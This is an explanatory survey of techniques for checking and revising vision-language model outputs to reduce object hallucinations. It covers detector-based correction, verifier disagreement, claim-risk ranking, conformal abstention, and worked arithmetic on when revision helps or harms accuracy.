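A well-written question doesn't help if the model never receives the detail needed to answer it. Many systems shrink an image before the model processes it, which can make two different images identical. For example, if a system halves the width by averaging pairs of neighbouring pixels, a pair with brightness 100 and 100 and a pair with brightness 110 and 90 both become one pixel with brightness 100.

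Cakiroglu and colleagues used this effect to build pairs of images with different correct answers. Bicubic resampling, a common method of halving an image, gives exactly the same result if four neighbouring columns of pixels are changed in the proportions 1, −3, 3 and −1. In one pair, one image has three marks and the other has two, but the model receives identical data for both. They confirmed identical data for 45 pairs across three models' image processing.

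They also proved that any verifier given identical input for both cases in a pair is equally likely to accept a given claim in each, so its balanced accuracy on the pair is exactly 50%. Without new information from the image, looking again, reasoning for longer or voting over many replies can't change that. If even a small difference between the inputs remains, some verifier could in principle use it.

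Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed these pairs deliberately and did not measure how often ordinary errors have this cause. Among the bicubic settings they examined, the construction worked only when the system shrank the image by a whole-number factor. It is impossible when the model receives the image at its original resolution. It is hard to tell whether a detail was lost or the model failed to use it, because the output looks the same either way.

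MirageCheck also depends on the model to suggest a useful rival. If the model suggests "notebook" instead of "tablet", Contrast might generate a question about whether there is a clip at the top, and the clip's absence would count against "clipboard". The system would correctly stop accepting "clipboard", but its only replacement, "notebook", would also be wrong. If the rival were "a sheet of paper", Contrast might generate a question about whether the object is rigid. Measure would return yes, Bind would select "clipboard", and the error would pass. Good rivals may often be missing, since the models seldom corrected a wrong answer when they retried the question.

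## Checking against detectors, cropped images and other models

A separate tool may not miscount the same images as the model, so a disagreement between the two is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which is right. Suppose a model counts correctly in 80 of 100 images, and a detector is also right 80% of the time, independently of the model. The detector counts correctly in 16 of the 20 images the model got wrong, but miscounts in 16 of the 80 the model got right. A system that always adopted the detector's number would fix 16 answers and introduce 16 new errors. To improve accuracy, it needs a tool that is more accurate than the model on that kind of claim, or a way to recognise when the tool is reliable.

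### Woodpecker

An early system of this kind comes from Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*. It has five stages:

1. GPT-3.5, working only from the text, picks out the main objects in the draft, such as the trucks, the woman and the clipboard.
2. It writes questions about their attributes, such as "What is the woman holding?" A fixed template adds questions about whether each object is there and how many there are.
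3. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever object a user names, answers the questions about existence and number. BLIP-2, an older vision-language model that gives short answers, handles the rest.
4. A text model turns the answers into statements such as "There are 2 trucks."
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the draft to match these statements and adds the coordinates of a box around each object, so that a reader can check the correction.

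Yin and colleagues tested four models on small versions of POPE, each with 300 yes/no questions. The table shows accuracy before and after correction.

| Model | Random absent objects | Adversarial absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.0% → 87.7% | 73.3% → 80.7% |
| Otter | 72.3% → 86.7% | 66.7% → 83.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0% → 86.3% | 56.3% → 81.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% → 85.3% | 55.0% → 82.3% |

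With random objects, the models' scores were 31 points apart before correction and within 2.4 points of one another after it. The corrected answers came mostly from the detector, so it hardly mattered which model had written the draft. Yin and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that always answered yes. After correction, 79.2% of its answers were right on the existence, count, position and colour questions in MME, a yes/no benchmark. The program's drafts contained no information about the images, so that figure measures the tools and the rewriting.

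Such tools can help a strong model less and harm it more. With random objects, Woodpecker reduced the number of absent objects that LLaVA reported as present from 18 to 5. But the number of real objects reported as absent rose from 24 to 32, presumably because the detector missed them. Woodpecker raised LLaVA's MME score for position only from 53 to 55 out of 200, while the score for counts rose from 95 to 160. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 was weak at spatial questions and that GPT-3.5 may have had difficulty working out positions from coordinates.

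Later tests of Woodpecker were less favourable. Zhang, Wan and colleagues applied it to captions while testing their own method, DeGF, in *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). CHAIR per caption fell only from 26.2% to 24.9% for LLaVA-1.5 and stayed at 31.2% for InstructBLIP. Mao and colleagues tried a version of Woodpecker with newer models. It raised Qwen3-VL 8B's average POPE accuracy by 1.3 points and left its total MME score unchanged, but lowered InternVL3.5 8B's total MME score from 743 to 715 out of 800.

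### How Kestrel checks and changes an answer

Kestrel, the system by Mao and colleagues, is more cautious about overruling the model. Suppose a user asks "Are there three trucks at the dock?" and the model answers yes.

The model first writes a claim to check, such as "There are three trucks", and labels its type as existence, count, colour or position. It also names a target for the tool to search for. For a count, the target must be a bare noun ("truck") so that the tool isn't told how many to find.

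The segmentation program SAM3 then searches for the target and returns a mask for each match, marking the pixels that belong to it. Kestrel uses the masks to draw boxes around the objects and cut out enlarged crops. It also converts the results into short pieces of text:

| Claim type | Text evidence | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | whether there is at least one match | SAM3 |
| Count | the number of masks | SAM3 |
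| Colour | a description of the object's colour | the vision-language model, looking at the crop and the full image |
| Position | where the box lies, or how the centres of two boxes relate | SAM3 |

Each piece of evidence has an identifier. The vision-language model now acts as a judge, marking the claim supported, contradicted or insufficient and outputting a confidence between 0 and 1. It is instructed to use only the supplied evidence, to cite the identifiers and not to rely on common sense.

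Kestrel's update gate lets the answer change only if the judge has cited evidence for the claim and its confidence reaches a threshold. The threshold is between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the type of claim. If the evidence falls short, Kestrel keeps the current answer and looks for stronger evidence in another round, with a record of the earlier rounds. It stops before the third round if the answer is stable and two verdicts in a row are "supported".

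Kestrel is therefore only partly independent of the model it corrects. SAM3 supplies the count, but the model describes the colours and judges all the evidence. The gate also relies on a confidence score that the model generates, so an overconfident model could pass the gate with weak evidence.

### What the tools gained

Mao and colleagues ran POPE on three image collections (COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA), each with random, popular and adversarial absent objects. The table compares methods applied to Qwen3-VL 8B. The first three columns give accuracy with adversarial objects, and the last gives the average over all nine tests.

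| Method | COCO | A-OKVQA | GQA | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 86.2% | 81.9% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Zoom tool | 86.1% | 78.0% | 78.3% | 85.9% |
| DeGF | 86.9% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| Woodpecker | 87.1% | 83.3% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| OPERA | 87.5% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| Kestrel | 87.5% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 89.8% |

Kestrel's average gain was 3.31 points, and its gain with InternVL3.5 was 3.03. It helped most with popular and adversarial objects, where the plain model was weakest. But OPERA, which uses no outside evidence and changes how the model chooses its words, achieved more than half of Kestrel's gain. External evidence therefore probably accounts for closer to 1.4 points than 3.3.

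Mao and colleagues report that Kestrel changed few right answers to wrong ones. On COCO, accuracy rose from 87.37% to 89.45% over 9,000 questions, so Kestrel corrected about 187 more answers than it made wrong. The plain model made about 1,137 errors, and about 950 answers were wrong after Kestrel finished.

On MME, Kestrel raised Qwen3-VL's score from 731.66 to 760 out of 800. Each of the four parts is scored by adding the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. The scores are consistent with 60 questions about 30 images in each part. If so, the 5-point gain on the existence part came from one more correct answer, and the total gain of 28.34 points came from only three to nine more out of 240.

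The zoom tool let the same Qwen model enlarge parts of the image. This improved accuracy on all three random tests but reduced it by 3.8 points on adversarial A-OKVQA and by 3.2 points on adversarial GQA. Overall, the model did slightly worse with the tool. A crop can reveal detail, but the same model selects and interprets it, so the model's biases can still cause errors. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the extra errors were invented objects or missed ones. On MME, the tool raised the total score by 11.67 points.

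Access to SAM3 was no guarantee either, as Mao and colleagues found when they removed parts of Kestrel and repeated the COCO test:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 87.37% |
| SAM3 added, without the rest of the procedure | 87.50% |
| Checking and revision, without SAM3 or its text evidence | 87.58% |
| SAM3 with checking and revision, but no text evidence | 88.61% |
| Everything except the update gate | 89.30% |
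| Full Kestrel | 89.45% |

SAM3 alone added 0.13 points and the procedure without it added 0.21, but together they added 2.08. Putting the results into words mattered more than the gate, perhaps because a judge can use "2 trucks" more easily than an image with two coloured outlines. The gate accounted for 0.15 points, or about 14 answers in 9,000. It may matter more for long captions, which contain many correct statements that a revision could damage, but these tests used only yes/no questions.

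Most of the gain came from the first round, which brought accuracy to 89.28%. About half the questions went to a second round, which raised accuracy to 89.45%, and a third round didn't help. Kestrel took 18.75 seconds per question on average, 24 times as long as the plain model.

### Using a second model

Detectors are of little use for checking a claim such as "The woman is checking a delivery". A second vision-language model can check almost any claim, and using one avoids the bias a model can have toward its own draft. How much this helps depends on how capable the second model is.

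Zhu and colleagues tested this by having InternVL3 models with 2, 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters judge answers from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. When the judge rejected an answer, the Qwen model tried again. Adding a judge improved both Qwen models on everyday photographs, school science and tables, and larger judges generally produced better results.

As in the self-checking tests, some of that improvement may come from the extra attempts. The test also varied the judge's size without including an equally large judge from the Qwen family, so it can't isolate the benefit of using an independent judge. In practice, anyone who can run a 38-billion-parameter judge on every answer could have that model answer the questions instead.

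The level of disagreement among several verifiers can provide another kind of evidence. In *VERDICT* (2026), Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues have a model propose three versions of each reasoning step. Three verifiers then score every version from 0 to 1, one for consistency with the image, one for logic and one for relevance to the question.

A plain average would treat scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 the same as three scores of 0.7. VERDICT separates these cases by pulling the verifiers' scores towards one another:

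adjusted score = (average of the other two adjusted scores + λ × original score) / (1 + λ)

A higher λ keeps a verifier closer to its original score. λ is 1.5 for the image verifier, 1.0 for logic and 0.8 for relevance. Solving the three equations together turns scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 into about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their mean is 0.71, and their average distance from it is 0.11. A step passes if the mean is above 0.6 and the average distance is below 0.1, so this one fails on distance. Three scores of 0.7 pass because their average distance is zero.

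VERDICT keeps the passing version with the highest mean score. If none passes, it picks the one with the best balance of high scores and low disagreement. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B over six benchmarks from 66.3% to 70.2%. Choosing by mean score alone reached 68.7%, so taking disagreement into account added about 1.5 points.

In the main test, however, all three verifiers were copies of the model that wrote the reasoning, each with a different prompt. Sinha and colleagues also used the Qwen verifiers to check models from three other families on 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning. Those models gained 2.5 to 4.0 points, compared with 2.9 for Qwen itself. Their average gain was only slightly larger than Qwen's, which is weak evidence that checking across families helps.

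Verifier size also mattered here. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter verifiers with 2-billion-parameter ones, accuracy on 3DSRBench fell 0.44 points below that of the model without verification.

Disagreement is only a moderate warning sign. A step from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer has higher disagreement than a step from reasoning that ended in a right one about 65% of the time, where chance would be 50%. On one benchmark, 73% of the rejected steps came from reasoning that still reached the right answer. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that if all the verifiers confidently make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to detect.

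### Generated images and evidence for each reasoning step

DeGF, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses an image generator to turn the draft into a picture. For the loading dock, this might show three trucks and a clipboard. The vision-language model then writes its answer again, and DeGF compares the model's word probabilities given the real image with those given the generated one. DeGF combines the two sets of probabilities where they are similar, but where they differ strongly it steers the answer away from words that the generated image makes more likely.

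With LLaVA-1.5, the method cut CHAIR per caption from 26.2% to 18.4% without making captions shorter, but took about four times as long. The newer Qwen3-VL gained less than one point on POPE. The generator can also draw the wrong number of trucks, and the method needs access to the model's internal probabilities.

In *CoRGI*, Yi and Shang (2026) look for evidence for each step of a finished chain of reasoning. A small classifier decides whether a step needs a visual check, Grounding DINO finds the relevant region, and a vision-language model describes it. The model then answers using both the reasoning and the descriptions.

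CoRGI improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores over the same kind of reasoning without checks, by 0.1 points on ScienceQA and up to 4.0 on HallusionBench. Describing the whole image instead of the selected region lowered scores by 0.1 to 2.5 points on the benchmarks in that comparison, so locating the evidence helped, but often only slightly. Yi and Shang note that CoRGI doesn't revise the reasoning chain, which leaves early mistakes in place.

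### Matching the evidence to the claim

No single tool suits every claim in the loading-dock draft. The following is a reasonable starting point:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | a detector or segmentation program | misses rare, small or partly hidden objects, and may accept a lookalike |
| Count | the number of masks or boxes | can split one object into two or merge objects that overlap |
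| Colour or other attribute | an enlarged crop and a second model | shadows distort colours, and a crop removes the surroundings |
| Text in the image | a text-recognition program and an enlarged crop | confuses similar characters, such as 4 and A |
| Position | the coordinates of boxes | flat coordinates don't measure depth, and "left" depends on whose viewpoint is meant |
| Action or relation | a second vision-language model | may share training data, and therefore mistakes, with the first |
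| Outside fact | a document or a search | may be out of date or describe something else |

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a detector finds no clipboard, the object may be absent or just hard to detect. Searching for both "clipboard" and "tablet" is more informative, but a detector may match both names to the same object. Cropping the image to that object and asking whether it has a clip at the top could then help decide which name is right.

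For the truck count, suppose SAM3 finds three possible trucks with confidence scores of 0.94, 0.91 and 0.42, the last of which is a detached trailer. Kestrel's usual cut-off for a match is 0.5, so two masks remain and the text evidence lists two trucks. If the judge marks "There are three trucks" as contradicted with a confidence of 0.93, that verdict passes even the strictest gate, so the answer can change.

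If the trailer had scored 0.55, SAM3 would have returned three masks, and the judge would probably have called the false claim supported. A cautious system could therefore repeat the count with slightly higher and lower cut-offs. If the count changes, the system could send a crop of the doubtful vehicle to a second model and ask whether the vehicle has a driver's cab.

The tool should also have proven accurate on similar images. The best models of late 2026 score above 92% on Roboflow's counting benchmark, so a detector that is right 85% of the time would often replace a correct count with a wrong one. Before letting any tool override the model, a developer should run both on a few hundred images with known counts and examine the cases where their counts differ.

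## Revising the text without adding new errors

After "three trucks" is rejected, the reviser must still decide what the text should say instead. This is fairly easy if the reviser knows exactly what is wrong. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) reports a test on captions in which 7.0% of object mentions were false. A strong language model that received a perfect list of the errors, but not the image, cut this to 0.8%. When an automatic detector supplied the list, GPT-5.2 cut it only to 2.7%. Most of the remaining errors probably came from the detector rather than the rewriting.

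### Correct, delete, hedge or decline

A reviser can do four things with a claim that has failed its check:

| Choice | The trucks | The clipboard | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Two white delivery trucks are parked…" | "She is holding a tablet." | a wrong replacement is a new error |
| Delete | "White delivery trucks are parked…" | no mention of the object | the reader can't tell that anything is missing |
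| Hedge | "Two or three white delivery trucks are parked…" | "She is holding a tablet or a clipboard." | the text is vaguer |
| Decline | "I can't tell how many trucks there are." | "I can't tell what she is holding." | the reader has to look for the answer |

Five of the draft's seven claims are true. Correcting the two false claims produces a text with seven true claims, while deleting them produces a text with five. Both texts are accurate, but the corrected one contains more information.

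Correction is riskier when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose a text contains 100 claims, 90 of them right, and the verifier rejects six of the ten wrong claims and nine of the right ones. If the reviser deletes every rejected claim, 81 right claims and four wrong ones remain. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the text loses nine true statements. If the reviser has to replace every rejected claim, it makes those nine wrong, and even with perfect replacements for the six errors, only 87 of the 100 claims end up right. The reviser therefore needs permission to recheck a rejected claim and keep it.

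Deletion is the easiest kind of revision to control. *HaloProbe* marks the suspect objects in a caption and instructs an editing model to remove only those. The editing model may not add objects, and it may change unmarked text only to make small grammatical repairs. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that removes object claims that score below a threshold, without using the original model to generate new text.

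*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) points out that revision can make captions monotonous or thin. Its method includes an extra step in which the model adds missing visual details but may not mention any object it has already rejected. This restriction stops old errors from returning, but the new details also need checking.

To correct a claim, the reviser needs evidence about what is true. In the aerial test, revisers given the image made more replacements and fewer plain deletions. A reviser without the image had the lowest error rate, but the test used CHAIR, which gives no credit for a correct replacement.

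A hedge is most useful when it names the remaining possibilities. If the object is a tablet, "a tablet or a clipboard" includes the right answer, while "possibly a clipboard" does not. A reasonable policy is to correct a claim when the evidence supports a specific replacement, hedge when two values remain plausible, and delete doubtful details the user didn't ask about. If the user asked how many trucks there are and the evidence is inconclusive, the model should state that the count is uncertain.

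### How TIGER picks the claims to repair

TIGER, the system by Zhao and colleagues that compares lists of triples, re-examines only a few claims in each round:

1. The model lists the facts it sees in the image. This list stays fixed.
2. The model writes a draft.
3. In a separate call without the image, the model turns the draft into triples.
4. A program compares the two lists and gives each claim in the draft a risk score.
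5. The model receives the image, the draft and the riskiest fifth of the claims, and revises the draft.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, for up to five rounds on captions.

The prompt in step 5 instructs the model to correct a listed claim that contradicts the image, keep one that the image supports, and remove one that it can neither verify nor replace. It must leave other claims alone, apart from minimal edits for coherence. The draft is still in the model's context, so it may influence the revision, even though the separate lists keep it from influencing which claims are rechecked.

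To score the claims, a small language model first rates how similar two subjects, two relations or two objects are, from 0 to 1. The rest is arithmetic:

- Similarity of two triples = (subject similarity + relation similarity + object similarity) / 3
- Support = the claim's highest similarity to any fact in the image list
- Conflict = the highest value, over the image list, of ½ × (subject similarity + relation similarity) × (1 − object similarity)
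- Risk = (1 − support) + λ × conflict, where λ is 0.5 for captions

Suppose the image list contains the draft's five true claims plus (trucks, count, 2) and (woman, holding, tablet). Let identical words have a similarity of 1, unrelated words 0, "clipboard" and "tablet" 0.4, and "3" and "2" 0.7. The clipboard claim most closely matches the tablet fact, so its support is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8. Its conflict is ½ × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its risk is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5.

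| Claim in the draft | Support | Conflict | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (woman, holding, clipboard) | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.50** |
| (trucks, count, 3) | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.35** |
| (trucks, is, white) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (trucks, at, loading dock) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (woman, wearing, green jacket) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (woman, exists in, image) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (sign, reads, GATE 4) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

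A fifth of seven claims, rounded up, is two, so TIGER selects exactly the two errors.

The true claims about the trucks and the woman are also at some risk. Under this formula, "the trucks are white" conflicts with "there are two trucks" because the subjects match and the objects differ. Zhao and colleagues intend the conflict score to be near zero unless both the subject and the relation match, but the formula averages the two, so a matching subject alone gives a conflict of 0.5.

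TIGER also allows for gaps in the image list by letting a claim draw support from other claims about the same thing, multiplied by 0.7 for each link between them. If the list had missed the green jacket, the jacket claim's direct support would be only 0.33 and its risk 0.92. Because "There is a woman" has full support, the jacket claim's support would rise to 0.7 and its risk would fall to 0.55. It would still rank first and take one of the two places, leaving the truck count for a later round. The same rule would also raise the support for a claim about an invented red cap.

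### What the theory promises

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the draft's total risk, the sum of its claims' scores, after *T* rounds:

expected risk ≤ (1 − αε)^*T* × initial risk + (β + ξ)/(αε)

Here α is the share of claims selected in each round, and ε is the minimum fraction by which a repair reduces a selected claim's risk on average. β is the upper limit on the average risk that each round of repairs adds to other claims, and ξ is the upper limit on the average risk added by mistakes in turning the new draft into triples.

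The first term shrinks with every round. The second is a floor that more rounds don't lower, because each round can add new errors while fixing old ones. If α is 0.2 and ε is 0.5, the first term shrinks by 10% a round. If side effects and extraction mistakes add up to 0.05 a round, the floor is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, the same risk as the clipboard error in the example.

The bound applies to TIGER's own risk score, not the number of false statements. It also assumes that repair reduces the risk of every selected claim on average, which can't hold once the errors are gone. For example, if TIGER selects "the trucks are white" and the model correctly keeps it, the claim's risk stays at 0.25.

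### TIGER's results

Zhao and colleagues compared four versions on 1,000 COCO images using the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. BERTScore measures how closely a caption resembles human-written ones, and higher is better.

| Version | CHAIR per caption | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 7.0% | 0.588 |
| Repair with feedback written while reading the draft | 8.0% | 0.528 |
| Repair with separate fact lists, without ranking | about 7.0% | 0.603 |
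| Full TIGER, with risk ranking | 5.0% | 0.643 |

These rates are low, and ordinary feedback added only about ten faulty captions per 1,000, while TIGER removed about 20. The reported error bars are 0.8 points for the draft and 0.7 for TIGER, so the one-point rise from ordinary feedback is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*. The drop in BERTScore is better evidence that ordinary feedback did harm. TIGER's two-point improvement is more convincing than the one-point rise, though still uncertain.

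Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the feedback mentioned an object that was absent but typical of the scene, such as a boat on open water. The rate was 5.0% with ordinary feedback, 4.0% with unranked lists and 2.0% with TIGER. They interpret the drop as the feedback being less influenced by which objects usually appear together. But "there is no boat" also counts as a mention, and TIGER's feedback covers only a fifth of the claims, so it has fewer chances to mention any object.

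The image list doesn't have to be complete. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 30% of its facts at random, CHAIR rose only from 5.0% to 5.4%. When they replaced the model's list with the output of the detector Grounding DINO, which supplied no attributes, relations or counts, CHAIR was 5.5%, but BERTScore fell from 0.643 to 0.615.

The results are less encouraging for errors like the truck count. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, TIGER's answers resembled the reference answers more closely in six of eight categories, but scores fell slightly for counting and attributes.

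An appendix gives CHAIR per caption for three commercial models:

| Model | Draft only | Ordinary feedback | Separate lists, no ranking | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

TIGER had the lowest rate for all three models. Ordinary feedback harmed only Claude Haiku's results. It made no difference for GPT-5.5 and removed almost half of Gemini's faulty captions. Ranking helped GPT-5.5 a lot but barely helped Claude Haiku. Woodpecker, the older detector-based system, reached 1.1% with Gemini, almost the same as TIGER. All three models are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

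The largest improvement came in a case study on disaster reports. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B wrote a situation report for one day each of a hurricane, a wildfire, a flood, an explosion and a tornado, working each time from social media posts, news text and six images. TIGER raised average precision against human-selected facts from 0.65 to 0.96 and recall from 0.60 to 0.65. One revision replaced "numerous road closures" with "a 9-mile stretch of Interstate 95 in Dillon County".

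That edit made the report more specific, but TIGER's standard revision prompt forbids new factual details. The gain also comes from only five reports, and much of the evidence was text. The gain therefore gives more support for the method's ability to reconcile a report with its sources than for its ability to correct a misread photograph.

### Editing a few words or rewriting everything

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the model all the image facts and having it rewrite the whole caption. CHAIR per caption was 6.5%, compared with 5.0% for repairing selected claims, and BERTScore was 0.600 instead of 0.643. The difference in CHAIR is only about twice the error bars, but it suggests that a list of true facts is less useful without directions about what to change.

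CapMAS, the captioning system that Jain and colleagues tested, rewrites the whole text. Its last prompt contains the caption, a list headed FACTS and a list headed NON-FACTS, with an instruction to write a version without the non-factual elements. For the loading dock, "there are three trucks" would be among the NON-FACTS. The prompt has no instruction to replace what is removed, so the result would probably be "White delivery trucks are parked at a loading dock". The prompt also has no instruction to leave correct sentences unchanged.

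CapMAS captions averaged 190 words, compared with 348 for the plain model, but did equally well in the test for omissions. The rewrite may still have removed useful details, because merging five captions beforehand may have added others, which could have offset the loss.

A much stricter prompt comes from Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, a paper about defending models against images altered to fool them. A text model receives a short caption and answers to several check questions, and may edit the caption only in one of two situations:

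- An answer of "no" directly contradicts something in the caption.
- At least two "yes" answers support the same alternative, and no answer speaks against it.

If the answers are unclear, the caption stays unchanged. Like Kestrel's confidence threshold, this rule prevents weak evidence from altering correct text. When an edit is allowed, the model may change only the words shown to be wrong and may not shorten the sentence or drop adjectives.

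Suppose the model answers "no" to "Are there exactly three trucks?" and "two" to "How many trucks are there?" The gate opens, and "three" becomes "two". If both answers are "unclear", "three" stays, whereas TIGER's prompt would remove the number. Keeping it makes sense when most of the draft is right and details matter, but removing it is safer when a false statement could do harm.

One weakness of the gate is that a single mistaken "no" is enough to open it. The full PDA system did little to harm or improve LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of unaltered COCO images, which scored 0.860 with it and 0.858 without it.

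If the model returns only replacement pairs, such as "three" → "two" and "clipboard" → "tablet", a program can make the substitutions and leave every other word unchanged, which a prompt can't guarantee. The model should also list any later text that depends on the error, such as a sentence about the third truck's driver.

### Rounds, time and stopping

TIGER needs two calls before the first revision and two more for each round, so five rounds take 12 calls. Zhao and colleagues measured the cost per image on a single graphics processor:

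| Version | CHAIR per caption | Calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 7.0% | 1 | 38.5 s |
| Three rounds | 5.5% | 8 | 133 s |
| Five rounds | 5.0% | 12 | 199.3 s |
| Early stopping, 2.71 rounds on average | 6.0% | 7.4 | 123 s |

Three rounds achieved three quarters of the reduction that five rounds did, in two thirds of the time. BERTScore was also slightly higher after three rounds (0.651) than after five (0.643). Three rounds is therefore a better default, unless tests on the user's own images show that more rounds help.

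Early stopping ends the process when the average risk per claim falls by less than 0.02 for two rounds in a row. Compared with always running three rounds, it saved only ten seconds and gave a slightly worse CHAIR score, although the difference in score is within the error bars.

All versions of TIGER also stop when every claim's risk is below 0.3. The five-round version still averaged five rounds, so this rule hardly ever applied. One likely reason is that true claims keep some risk, as in the loading-dock example. A simpler rule would be to stop when a round leaves the text unchanged or when a claim switches back and forth between two values.

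### Limiting the share of false statements

None of these methods promises how much of the final text is true. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, describe a way to keep the share of false claims below a chosen limit by withholding the doubtful ones. It uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that set a threshold from examples with known answers:

1. Score each example claim by how much more probable the model finds it with the image than with a black image.
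2. For each of 17 possible thresholds, count how many claims pass and how many of those are false.
3. From these counts, calculate a cautious upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for the fact that 17 thresholds had a chance to look good by luck.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the target, and withhold any new claim that scores below it.

This procedure gives 90% confidence that the error rate among asserted claims is within the target. Even if none of the claims that pass are false, reaching that confidence requires at least 49 passing claims for a 10% target and 101 for a 5% target.

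The drawback is that the model withholds many claims. Xu, Wu and colleagues therefore add a third option for borderline claims, besides asserting or withholding them, in which the system looks at the image again. It scores the claim against five enlarged, overlapping crops and keeps the highest score, because a small object that is really there may be clearer in one of them.

The threshold then has to change too, because taking the highest of several scores can raise a claim's score but never lower it, even when the claim is false. When the researchers kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in all 300 random splits of their data. The solution is to run the example claims through the same crops and set the threshold from the resulting scores. The rule for which claims count as borderline must also be fixed in advance, without using those examples.

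To test this on a model's own text, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,563 images and picked one mentioned object at random from each description. Of these objects, 20.6% were not in the image. The table shows the share of claims that the system could assert under each limit:

| Limit on false claims | Without looking again | With looking again |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 24% | 34% |
| 20% | 75% | 74% |

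At the 10% limit, looking again let the system assert 10 more of every 100 claims. But it still asserted only 34% of the claims, while 79.4% were true, so it withheld at least 57% of the true ones. At the 5% limit it could assert nothing, and at 20% the extra looks made no real difference. A description that leaves out two thirds of its objects is little use to most readers, so the method suits cases where a false statement does much more harm than a missing one.

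One version of the system chose crops by their resemblance to the named object and stopped rechecking a claim as soon as it passed. Stopping early reduced the average number of crops from 5 to 3.96 at the 10% limit and 3.22 at the 20% limit, without changing any decision.

The guarantee covers only claims about which objects are present, in images similar to the examples. The proof relies on taking one claim per image, and errors within a caption often depend on one another, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to every claim in a long description. It also applies to the average over many claims, so any single asserted claim can still be false.

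The score barely beat chance at telling true claims about counts and colours from false ones, so the system would have to withhold both kinds of detail. At the loading dock, it might report that there are trucks but would withhold both the wrong number and the correct colour.

Claims about left and right were just as hard until the researchers replaced the black comparison image with a mirrored copy of the original. Mirroring makes a true claim such as "the woman is to the left of the trucks" false, so its probability should fall. The chance that a true claim scored higher than a false one rose from 57% to 77%. Turning images upside down didn't work for "above" and "below", probably because the model rarely sees upside-down scenes.

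## Measuring whether the whole procedure helps

Suppose one round of checking corrects the truck count in the loading-dock draft but also changes the green jacket to blue. The draft started with two errors, the count and the clipboard, and it still has two, the clipboard and the jacket. A high detection rate would not show this, because the number of errors left also depends on whether revision changes claims that were already right.

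### The net change per claim

Five shares determine the result:

- *p* is the share of claims in the draft that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags.
- *f* is the share of flagged wrong claims that the reviser makes right.
- *a* is the share of right claims that the verifier flags.
- *h* is the share of flagged right claims that the reviser makes wrong or removes.

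Wrong claims make up *p* of the draft. The verifier flags *d* of them and the reviser fixes *f* of those, so the gain is *p·d·f*. Right claims make up the other 1 − *p*, and by the same steps the loss is (1 − *p*)·*a·h*. Therefore:

net change per claim = *p·d·f* − (1 − *p*)·*a·h*

Here *d* is 1 minus the false acceptance rate, and *a* is the false rejection rate. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for text-only models. The formula assumes that the reviser doesn't change unflagged claims. It counts only correct claims, so deleting a wrong claim doesn't change the result, even though the text becomes more accurate.

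VeriMap, the audit of six small models on medical images, provides realistic values for the verifier. Its averages imply *d* = 0.27 and *a* = 0.16 for a plain verdict, and *d* = 0.60 and *a* = 0.38 for the stricter MirageCheck. The table applies these values to 100 claims and assumes that the reviser fixes 70% of the wrong claims it receives (*f* = 0.7) and spoils 30% of the right ones (*h* = 0.3).

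| Wrong claims | Check | Fixed | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Plain verdict | 2.8 | 4.1 | **−1.2** |
| 15 | MirageCheck | 6.3 | 9.7 | **−3.4** |
| 59 | Plain verdict | 11.2 | 2.0 | **+9.2** |
| 59 | MirageCheck | 24.8 | 4.7 | **+20.1** |

In the top row, for example, the procedure fixes 15 × 0.27 × 0.7 = 2.8 claims and spoils 85 × 0.16 × 0.3 = 4.1. Each check has the same *d* and *a* at both error rates, and the reviser is also the same, so whether a given check helps or harms depends only on the number of errors in the draft. When 85 of the 100 claims are right, even a modest false-alarm rate can flag more right claims than wrong ones, and a stricter check makes this worse.

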